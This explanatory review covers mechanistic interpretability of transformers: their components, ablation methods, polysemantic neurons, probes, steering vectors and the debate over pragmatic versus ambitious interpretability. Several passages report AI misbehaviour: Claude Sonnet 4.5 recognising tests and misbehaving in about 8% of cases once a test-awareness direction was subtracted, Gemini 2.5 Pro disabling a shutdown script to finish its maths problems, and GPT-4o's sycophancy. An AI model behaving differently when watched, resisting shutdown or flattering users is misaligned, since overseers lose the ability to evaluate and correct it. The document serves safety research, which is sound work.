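# Breaking a neural network into mechanisms, and handling units that serve several functions

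## The parts of a transformer and what it means to take it apart

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers divide the network into parts, work out what each part does, and test their account by experiment. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. Researchers have to work out the resulting method because nobody wrote it down, and it can be strange. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using a Fourier transform, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect.

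The field took shape in work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying single neurons, and even single weights, the way biologists study cells under a microscope. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended this approach to the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the difficulty since then has been in choosing which parts to divide a network into. Neurons, attention heads and layers are the obvious choices, but a single one often serves several unrelated functions, and an explanation based on badly chosen parts can be wrong no matter how carefully researchers test it.

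### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network contains two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. The network computes the activations from each input, so they differ from input to input.

A transformer language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Each token starts as a vector from a lookup table, its embedding. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. If $x^{\ell}$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

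$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(x^{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(x^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(x^{\ell-1})\big),$$

where Attn and MLP are the two kinds of sublayer described below. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score (a logit) per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Each layer adds its output to the stream without overwriting what is there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the vector at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and that information stays in it unless a later layer subtracts it. They saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by reading a piece of information and writing back its negative. The additive structure makes transformers comparatively easy to take apart, because a token's final score splits into a share for the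 embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP.

The split is approximate because transformers also rescale the stream before each sublayer, a step called layer normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this rescaling as fixed for any given input, which is a good approximation. The shares also count only direct effects, so a head whose share is close to zero may still matter a great deal if a later layer uses what it wrote.

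### Attention heads

Attention is the only part of the transformer that moves information from one token position to another. An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. At position $i$ a head adds

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^{\top}(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right).$$

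The head computes a "query" vector $W_Q x_i$ from the current position $i$ and a "key" vector $W_K x_j$ from each position $j$ up to and including $i$. Each position's score is higher the better its key matches the query, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For instance, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head then passes the vector at each position through $W_V$ and $W_O$ and adds up the results using these weights.

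$W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where a head reads from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment. If we run a model that has only attention layers, record the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the output scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. All the nonlinearity therefore comes from computing where each head reads.

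The separation also explains a kind of mistake. In a one-layer model, a single head may read from an earlier "keep" and make both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. What the head copies depends only on "keep", not on whether the current word is "in" or "at", so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors when they read the weights of small models. This was an early case of using a model's structure to predict a fault in its behaviour.

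### MLP neurons

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) acts on each position separately. Written as a sum over its neurons, it is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_k \sigma(w_k \cdot x + b_k)\, v_k + c.$$

Neuron $k$ takes the dot product of the stream $x$ with its input weights $w_k$, adds a constant $b_k$, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get its activation. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then multiplies its output vector $v_k$ by the activation and adds the result to the stream. With the ReLU, it adds $3v_k$ if $w_k \cdot x + b_k$ is 3, and nothing if it is −3. The last term, $c$, is a constant vector.

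An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at the midpoint of a 50-layer model, the 25 layers below contain about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream. The layers above contain about as many, and the neurons below can communicate with them only through the stream. An attention head is much smaller and often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions.

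Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, individual neurons have a special role in the computation. The coordinates of the residual stream have no such role, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. Neurons are therefore said to form a "privileged basis", which the stream lacks. This matters when choosing units, since there is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything, and somewhat more reason to hope that a single neuron does.

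Later models vary this design. Barez and colleagues' examples include grouped-query attention in Llama 3, where several heads share keys and values, and mixture-of-experts layers in DeepSeek-V3, which send each token through a few of many smaller MLPs. These variants still add their outputs to a residual stream.

### Features, circuits and mechanisms

Researchers use the word "feature" constantly but don't agree on what it means. In the glossary of Olah and colleagues, it means any scalar function of the input, in practice a neuron or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons in a layer). By that definition, a neuron that fires for both cats and cars is itself a feature, even though it mixes two concepts. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, define a feature as a human-interpretable property of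 the input that the activations encode. Their examples for the token "dog" are "animal", "pet" and "has four legs", so the cat-and-car neuron would carry several features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, not necessarily a straight direction, that predicts a concept and also causally affects how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour, so a pattern that only correlates with the concept doesn't qualify.

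Sharkey and colleagues concede that "feature" still has no satisfying formal definition. For most purposes, it can mean a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually assume that the network represents it as a direction in activation space, though this can be false. Other writers also use "feature" for the learned elements of a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting up activations. Sharkey and colleagues call these elements "latents" instead, because whether they match anything in the network is an open question in each case.

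A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that produces a given behaviour. The units were originally features, but Rai and colleagues note that researchers soon widened the term to cover whole attention heads and MLP layers. Their example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. A tokeniser may split "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Given "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the circuit needs two heads to predict "urs". The first records, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". The second, at the final "D", reads from that position and raises the score of "urs".

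"Mechanism" is a broader term than "circuit". Barez and colleagues use it for whatever organisation of activations and transformations inside the network produces the behaviour, and treat a circuit as one way of describing it. The distinction matters because a circuit diagram can be wrong or incomplete.

### Removing a unit to see what changes

The basic experiment is ablation, in which the researcher removes a unit's contribution and measures how the output changes. Later layers still need a number in its place, and the choice of number affects the result. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average over a set of inputs, and resampled ablation uses the unit's value on another input drawn at random.

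Suppose a unit has activations of 5, 6 and 10 on prompts A, B and C, so its mean activation is 7. Each point of activation adds one point to the score of the correct answer. For the resampled version, suppose the randomly drawn prompt is B.

| Ablation | Prompt A (activation 5) | Prompt C (activation 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 5 becomes 0, score falls by 5 | 10 becomes 0, score falls by 10 |
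| Mean | 5 becomes 7, score rises by 2 | 10 becomes 7, score falls by 3 |
| Resampled from B | 5 becomes 6, score rises by 1 | 10 becomes 6, score falls by 4 |

On prompt A, zero ablation makes the unit look helpful and mean ablation makes it look harmful. Both results are correct, because the two methods measure different things. Zero ablation measures everything the unit adds, including a constant part that carries no information about the prompt. Mean ablation leaves the constant part in place and measures only the variation around it. However, averaging the mean-ablation effects over prompts would hide the unit altogether in a case as linear as this one, because the effects on the three prompts are +2, +1 and −3, which sum to zero.

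Setting the unit to zero may also give the later layers a value they have never received from it, since this unit never went below 5. Sharkey and colleagues warn that pushing a model outside its training distribution can bring out unusual behaviour. A mean can be unnatural too, particularly when the unit is a vector and the average mixes cases that never occur together. Resampling at least uses values that the unit really takes, but it brings in information from an unrelated prompt, and the result varies with the draw, so researchers average over many draws. All three methods are special cases of activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces an activation with a chosen one, usually from a particular second prompt.

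### Decomposition, description, validation

Sharkey and colleagues describe this work as a cycle of three steps. In decomposition, researchers divide the network into parts. In description, they propose what each part does, ideally covering both what activates it and what happens downstream when it is active. In validation, they test whether the proposal predicts anything correctly. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have too often skipped validation and presented hypotheses as conclusions.

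The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, are a thorough example of one turn of the cycle. The units were single neurons, each described as firing for a curved edge at one orientation. Olah and colleagues found curves both in artificial images built to excite the neurons and in the photographs that excited them most. When they rotated those photographs, one detector's response gradually faded as its neighbour's grew. They worked out from the incoming weights how the neurons detect curves, and checked that later neurons used the detectors to build circles and spirals. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it largely mimicked the originals. They did not claim to have ruled out some rare second kind of input that also makes these neurons fire.

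A prediction about a unit depends on the description of the unit and on the assumption that the unit is a sensible thing to describe. When a test of the prediction fails, either could be wrong, and the experiment alone doesn't show whether to revise the description or divide the network into different units.

Sometimes the unit can stay the same and only its description needs to change. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, examined a neuron in the same classifier by starting from random noise and adjusting the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. The result had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then generated several images that differed from one another, and some had no eyes. "Fur texture" was a better description, and photographs broadly confirmed it, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture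 of dog fur.

At other times, no description of a unit works because the researcher has divided the network in the wrong place. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream holds the strength of "cat" plus the strength of "car", and another holds "cat" minus "car". A pure cat of strength 3 gives (3, 3), and a pure car of strength 3 gives (3, −3). The first coordinate alone responds equally to cats and cars, and refining its description doesn't help. The two are still separable, since half the sum of the coordinates gives "cat" exactly and half the difference gives "car". A description that needs another "or" after each new test is a fair sign that the division is wrong, though hardly proof.

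Real neurons behave much like that first coordinate. The 2017 article reported one, unit 55 of the layer called mixed4e, whose optimised images showed cats, foxes and cars, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described the same unit as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They found no property common to all three, since the images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine one at a time. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. According to the essay *Superposition is not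 just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

Neurons are still not arbitrary units. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random directions in a vision network seemed as meaningful as single neurons, but a later comparison by Bau, Zhou and colleagues favoured the neurons. In the experience of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do. This is a reason to start with the parts the architecture provides and to abandon them when they fail.

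A researcher usually begins by deciding whether to start from a behaviour, a concept or the parts themselves, then finds the layers and heads that carry the behaviour or concept and traces the connections between them into a circuit. The next step is to check whether those components also serve other tasks, because a description based on one task may be badly wrong about a component used in several. If a unit responds to unrelated things, it helps to find out why before replacing it with finer units. These can be sparse directions in the activations or pieces of the weight matrices, and the researcher then repeats the tracing with them. Some groups avoid part of this work by training networks that are easier to break into mechanisms. Researchers run tests at every step, and the last and hardest test is whether the parts named in the explanation can reproduce what the whole network does on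 their own.

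## Choosing whether to start from a behaviour, a concept or the parts

Interpretability researchers often sort their methods into top-down and bottom-up. Researchers working top-down start from a behaviour or concept and look for the parts of the network that produce or represent it. Those working bottom-up start from the parts and try to find out what each one does. The labels are useful, but they combine two choices that a researcher can make separately.

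Researchers choose both a direction of search and a level, meaning the size and type of unit to study. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, in which researchers divide the network into components and then look for the role of each, from concept-based interpretability, in which they begin with a role and look for components that fill it. The unit can be the whole pattern of activity in a layer, or a head, a neuron, a direction in activation space or a piece of the weights. Either approach works at any level. For example, researchers can start from a role at a very fine level by asking which single neuron tracks French text, or start from the parts at a coarse level by deleting whole layers in turn to see what the model loses.

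Writers use "top-down" and "bottom-up" differently. The participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from when GPT-4 was the leading model, define the field as bottom-up work that matches low-level components to pieces of human-understandable algorithms and builds upward. Their definition covers both the direction of the work and the level of explanation. Zou and colleagues, whose 2023 paper *Representation Engineering* made "top-down" a common label, mostly meant the level. They borrowed a contrast from neuroscience and sided with the "Hopfieldian" view, which explains cognition by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons, over the "Sherringtonian" view, which explains it by particular neurons and the connections between them. Their method also starts from a named concept such as honesty, so it is top-down in direction too.

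If neurons turn out to be bad units, that is a reason to change the level of analysis but not to stop working from parts to roles, because the researcher can divide the network into different parts.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed another set of levels, which differ in the type of explanation rather than the size of the unit. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) applies them to neural networks. The level of computational theory describes a system's goal as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The level of representations and algorithms describes how the system represents those inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The level of implementation describes how a physical or software medium carries out those steps.

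On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 = 4. One algorithm adds the numbers to get 16, then subtracts 12. Another converts each number to an angle, at 30° per hour, so 9 becomes 270° and 7 becomes 210°. The sum is 480°, which is a full turn plus 120°, or 4 o'clock. Both algorithms have the same computational description, and a researcher who sees only correct answers can't tell which one a network uses. The network mentioned earlier that learned modular addition with a Fourier transform did something closer to the second. A description of its implementation would also include which neurons and weights hold the angles.

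Davies and Khakzar point out that we learn almost nothing about a trained network from Marr's levels until somebody has interpreted it. Before then, we can only say that the activation vectors are the representations and that running the network is the algorithm, which is true but useless. They therefore split the middle level into semantic interpretation, the study of which properties the network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on them.

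Researchers who start from a concept usually get a semantic answer, while those who start from a behaviour usually hope for an algorithmic one. Neither answer is enough alone. If we know that a layer represents whether the subject of a sentence is plural, we still don't know what later layers do with that information. We can also identify the five heads that produce the right verb without knowing what they pass to each other. An explanation of a small unit isn't necessarily low-level, since "this neuron detects French" is a semantic claim.

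### Whether a network comes apart at all

Every decomposition assumes that the system is nearly decomposable. Herbert Simon used this term in his 1962 article *The Architecture of Complexity* for a system whose parts have strong interactions inside them and weak, but not negligible, interactions between them. His example was a building with walls that insulate fairly well between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Over a short time we can therefore study each room as if it were alone, and over a long time we only need the average temperature of the other rooms.

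A network has no slow and fast timescales within a single pass, but we can look for something similar with ablation. Let $f(A,B)$ be the score of the correct answer with two units in place, $f(A)$ the score with only A left, $f(B)$ the score with only B left, and $f(\varnothing)$ the score with both gone. Then

$$I = f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\varnothing)$$

measures how far the two units interact. It is zero when their effects simply add up. Here are three invented cases:

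| Relation between A and B | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | $I$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly independent | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Chain | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Backup | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −8 |

The researcher can study the nearly independent units one at a time. The chain resembles the two heads of the induction circuit, each of which is useless without the other. The backup pair is the difficult case, because removing either unit alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

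A network can have strong interactions and still be nearly decomposable, as long as the interactions cluster so that we can treat A and B as one part. Finding the clusters can take a lot of work, though, because a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs of heads, and some interactions only show up among three or more.

The assumption would be false if strong interactions were spread evenly through the network, because every boundary would then cut across many of them. A short explanation would also be impossible if a behaviour came from many thousands of contributions, each too small to matter alone. A boundary that works for one task might fail on the next if the units interact differently there.

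Any of these findings could also result from the choice of units rather than from the network itself. In the earlier cat-and-car example, neither coordinate made sense alone, yet the two concepts were still separable. Failing to find a good decomposition into neurons therefore doesn't show that the network has none. This makes the assumption that a good decomposition exists hard to refute, which is a reason for some caution about it.

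In *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treat the assumption as a working method that can fail. Scientists suppose that an activity divides into simpler activities and that particular parts perform them, and they continue until this proves wrong. The failure can show them where the organisation of the parts matters more than the parts themselves.

Simon expected complex systems in general to be nearly decomposable because he thought evolution favoured systems built from stable pieces. He illustrated this with two watchmakers. One builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces and loses little work when interrupted, while the other builds the whole watch in one go and has to start again. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts all of a network's weights together and doesn't obviously need stable subassemblies, so evidence that neural networks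 are nearly decomposable has to come from studying the networks themselves.

That evidence is mixed. The defender of mechanistic work in the GPT-4-era dialogue points to induction heads and to neurons that fire on French text. Some heads clearly take part in induction and others seem irrelevant to it, which is more structure than we would expect if the network were a mess. The sceptic answers that a neuron that fires on French text might do something more specific that only comes up in French. There are several such neurons, and they presumably don't all do the same thing. The participants also estimate that replacing induction heads with a program that does only strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of what the heads contribute to performance. If that is right, the structure is real, but most of what those heads do remains unexplained.

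### Matching the start to what the researcher has

When a researcher can test a behaviour using prompts with a clear right answer and a number that measures how strongly the model prefers it, the natural start is to ablate or patch large parts of the model and work down to smaller ones. The work can be slow. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how researchers at DeepMind spent months on a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of units that seemed to perform it. When they changed the task's format slightly, those units did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved too.

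Starting from a concept, with labelled examples of it, takes much less work. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk Nanda gave as head of the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none. The model had become good at noticing tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and prompts like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted that difference while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda also described himself as a convert to probes, which are small classifiers that read a concept from the activations. The main danger with both methods is finding a direction that tracks something that merely accompanies the concept, or something the network never uses.

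A researcher with neither a test nor a concept has to begin with the parts. Davies and Khakzar note that billion-parameter models have millions of neurons, and that the field has no accepted way to decide which ones deserve attention. Nobody can even bound the chance of having missed the important ones. A few striking examples can also mislead. Hendrycks and Hiscott recount that researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated one neuron in the language model BERT most strongly, but the pattern disappeared when they tried a different dataset.

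Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned directions, are one way to narrow the search when starting from the parts. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on them and found them useful for finding explanations that nobody had thought of, but worse than probes and simple steering when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. This suggests starting from the parts to generate hypotheses. Once a plausible concept or behaviour turns up, the researcher can build a dataset for it and use probes or simple steering, which need fewer resources.

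| What the researcher has | Suitable start | Cost | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A behaviour with a clean test | Ablate or patch large parts, then smaller ones | High; months for one task in a very large model | The account fits only the prompts the researcher tried |
| A concept with labelled examples | Train a probe, or take the difference between average activations | Low once good examples exist; controls take most of the effort | The direction tracks something that goes along with the concept, or the network doesn't use it |
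| Neither | Read the model's outputs, then split its activations or weights and inspect what turns up | High; thousands or millions of units to look at | A label based on a few strong examples fails on other data |

### The dispute over complete understanding

Researchers disagree much more about the eventual goal, which is whether anyone should still try to explain a network completely.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field should scale down its efforts to break networks into mechanisms and plan on the assumption that they will fail. They compare a large network to the weather or a brain. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a person in terms of individual neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation would have to compress an advanced model about a billion times, because the weights fill terabytes and an explanation that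 a person can grasp fills about a kilobyte. If that were possible, they say, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. A compressed account would also leave out the unusual cases, which carry much of the danger.

The argument from size is a good argument against a complete explanation that one person could hold in mind. It is much weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, or against a huge explanation that people consult in pieces, as engineers do with the drawings of an aircraft. The point about odd cases also counts against representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, because a single direction for honesty is a more drastic summary than most circuits.

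They also observe that models often keep most of their behaviour when someone removes entire layers, and conclude that the organisation between components is more informative than the components. But we would see the same result if layers backed each other up, as in the last row of the interaction table. Their list of failures includes saliency maps, some of which barely changed when researchers set parts of the model to random values. The Chinchilla and BERT cases are more relevant, because saliency maps highlight parts of the input and don't divide the network, and Davies and Khakzar class them with behavioural explanations.

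Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the argument that neural networks are too complex to understand. He argues that they should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up on living things. He also gives examples of analysis that led to better models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a leading image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer.

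Potts largely concedes that behavioural methods are more useful for safety at present. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and its developers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis contributed nothing. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

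The Sonnet 4.5 episode is close to the success story Potts was missing, but it does little to support the pursuit of complete explanations, since it needed only a subtraction. Nanda's team drew that conclusion. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced in December that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the past year. The team found its own progress and other people's disappointing, and most existing techniques struggled with long chains of thought and with models that act in complicated environments. Meanwhile, models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviours that researchers could study directly.

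The team now picks a goal that matters for safety and finds a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only when those fail. In one investigation, the team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it complied every time, so they did not need to look at its activations.

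Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that knowing the mechanism helps when several hypotheses predict the same behaviour, and compares this to using a debugger instead of guessing from a few printed values. He also expects future models to differ a lot from present ones, and thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works.

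The Sonnet result illustrates his first reason. The model may have been hiding bad behaviour during tests, or the vector may also have carried something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the 8%. Nanda's team raises the second explanation but doubts it. The test scores alone can't show which is right, but knowing what later layers did with the vector might.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most weights set to zero and found small circuits with readable connections. However, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication in which the extraction method could "find" circuits that the original model didn't really contain.

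Another disagreement is about how complete an explanation has to be. Researchers often measure this as the share of the model's performance that the explanation recovers:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and the baseline is something crude, such as guessing from word frequencies. Suppose the baseline's error is 6.00 and the model's is 2.00. A weaker model from the previous generation, with an error of 2.08, then scores 3.92/4.00, or 98%. An explanation that also scores 98% might cover only what the old model could do and miss everything new, including whatever made the new model dangerous.

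The sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* makes this argument about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and puts the required score at about 99%. The defender admits that he would be notably less optimistic if that were the requirement, but he doubts that it is. He thinks GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being 1% better everywhere, so explaining those few things could be valuable even with a much lower overall score. This seems a good reply for anyone who knows where to look. It doesn't help someone who wants to rule out a dangerous mechanism anywhere in the network, and the defender accepts that this would take something like 99.9%.

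*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects the pragmatic approach to the philosophy of William James and John Dewey, which treats two theories as equivalent in practice if they support the same predictions and interventions. By that standard, a circuit that allows reliable intervention is valuable even if nobody can prove that it matches the model's true computation. The paper also warns of a weakness in this approach, which is that researchers can claim success on easy proxy tasks while avoiding harder questions about whether their findings generalise. For example, a lie detector that only catches lies the model admits to could do very well on a benchmark but miss every lie the model carefully conceals.

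*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 criticism, puts the worry more strongly. Interpretability takes more resources than methods that look only at inputs and outputs, yet it has to beat them on the same tasks. The work that survives this competition may not be the work that produced understanding. That is a real risk, though some of Nanda's proxy tasks do test understanding. In one, researchers try to work out the hidden goal of a model that others have trained to have one. In another, they predict which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour.

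Other statements from 2026 lean towards practical tests but still support exploration. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field needs good evaluation criteria more than new methods, and should judge findings by whether they lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six orientations, which also include studying how mechanisms form during training. They say it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

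*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* offers an alternative to both sides of the dispute. It argues that pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones, and that people may be unable to reach a complete bottom-up understanding. It proposes training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting that model's behaviour from its activations. In one version, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder answers a person's questions using only that list. This would scale better than human effort. But the assistant is itself a network that nobody fully understands, so people would have to test its claims by experiment, just as they test their own.

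The two camps disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Nanda's team wants to keep reverse engineering as one approach among several, and says it would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked. The camps differ mostly on whether simple methods will keep working as models get better at recognising tests and hiding their reasons. A researcher who already has a concept and labelled examples doesn't need to settle that question before starting, because a probe takes so little effort to try.

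## Finding where a named concept is represented

To find where a model represents a concept, a researcher starts with two sets of prompts that differ in that concept and in as little else as possible, such as French sentences and their English translations. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream activations at one layer and token position, and looks for a direction that separates the two groups. Repeating this at every layer shows where the separation is clearest, and testing the direction on prompts not used to find it shows whether the separation holds on new text. Finally, the researcher moves activations along the direction and checks whether the output changes as expected.

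There are two common ways to get the direction. One is to train a linear probe, which computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from the activation $h$ and classifies the input as French if the score is positive. Training sets $w$ and $b$. The other is to subtract the average English activation from the average French one, which needs no training. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether layers held information such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

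### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions. Being in French adds (2, 0) to the activation, and being a question adds (4, 4).

| | Statement | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| French | (2, 0) | (6, 4) |

The French average is (4, 2) and the English average is (2, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly what French adds. But this direction makes a poor classifier because it uses only the first coordinate, which is 2 and 6 for French and 0 and 4 for English, and no threshold separates those values.

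A probe would learn to subtract the second coordinate from the first, so $w = (1, -1)$. Both French sentences then score 2 and both English ones score 0, because the question part cancels out. This direction works well for reading but badly for steering. To raise the English statement's score to 2, we could add $(1, -1)$, but this is the French contribution minus a quarter of the question contribution, a mixture that no prompt in the table produces. If we instead add the difference of means, the English statement becomes the French statement, and the English question becomes the French question.

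In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found a similar result in real models. Directions computed by subtracting the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones classified statements about as well as other probes did, but had more effect on the models' outputs.

The difference of means depends heavily on balanced data. If all our French examples were questions and all our English ones were statements, the difference would be (6, 4), and two thirds of its first coordinate and all of its second would come from the difference between questions and statements. More examples with the same imbalance wouldn't help.

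Removing a concept is also difficult. The usual method deletes everything along the unit direction $\hat d$, replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot \hat d)\hat d$. In our example, removing only French from the French question (6, 4) should give the English question (4, 4), but this method gives (0, 4). It removes part of the question contribution too, because the two directions overlap.

### Representation engineering and its reliability

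In 2023, Zou and colleagues generalised this procedure in *Representation Engineering*. They gave a model paired instructions, such as to behave honestly or dishonestly, and took the difference between the activations in each pair. They used the main direction of variation among these differences (the first principal component) as their "reading vector" for honesty. They used such vectors to monitor a model as it wrote, and added or subtracted them to change its behaviour. The subtraction that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave in tests is a similar method.

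Later work found that these directions are useful but inconsistent. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on individual inputs as well as on average. The effect varied widely from input to input, and for some concepts it was the opposite of what was intended on a large share of inputs. Part of the apparent success also came from irrelevant biases, such as a preference for one answer letter over another.

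In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods for detecting concepts and controlling output in two Gemma 2 models. Difference of means was among the best at detecting concepts, but asking for the concept in the prompt controlled the output better than every method that edited activations. That is a good reason to try a prompt first if the goal is only to change behaviour, though it matters less if the goal is to learn what the model represents.

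Probes can also fail on new data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes failed to generalise to simple changes such as adding "not".

### When a probe finds something the network doesn't use

Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the information is available to the probe. Suppose the later layers in our example read only the second coordinate. The probe still separates French from English without error, but the French contribution has no effect on the output.

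In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks on data in which a property such as tense did not help solve the task, and found that probes could still recover the property from the activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from BERT's activations and measured how much its word predictions suffered. Probe accuracy for a property poorly predicted how much removing it harmed those predictions.

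A powerful probe can also learn to predict a property that the network itself doesn't represent. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving each word an arbitrary label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on arbitrary labels can memorise words, so its success on a real property is weak evidence that the network represents that property.

### Testing a small algorithm inside the network

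Probes and steering test one concept at a time. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests a hypothesis about how several quantities combine into an answer. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model, then looks for directions in the network that behave like the variables in that model.

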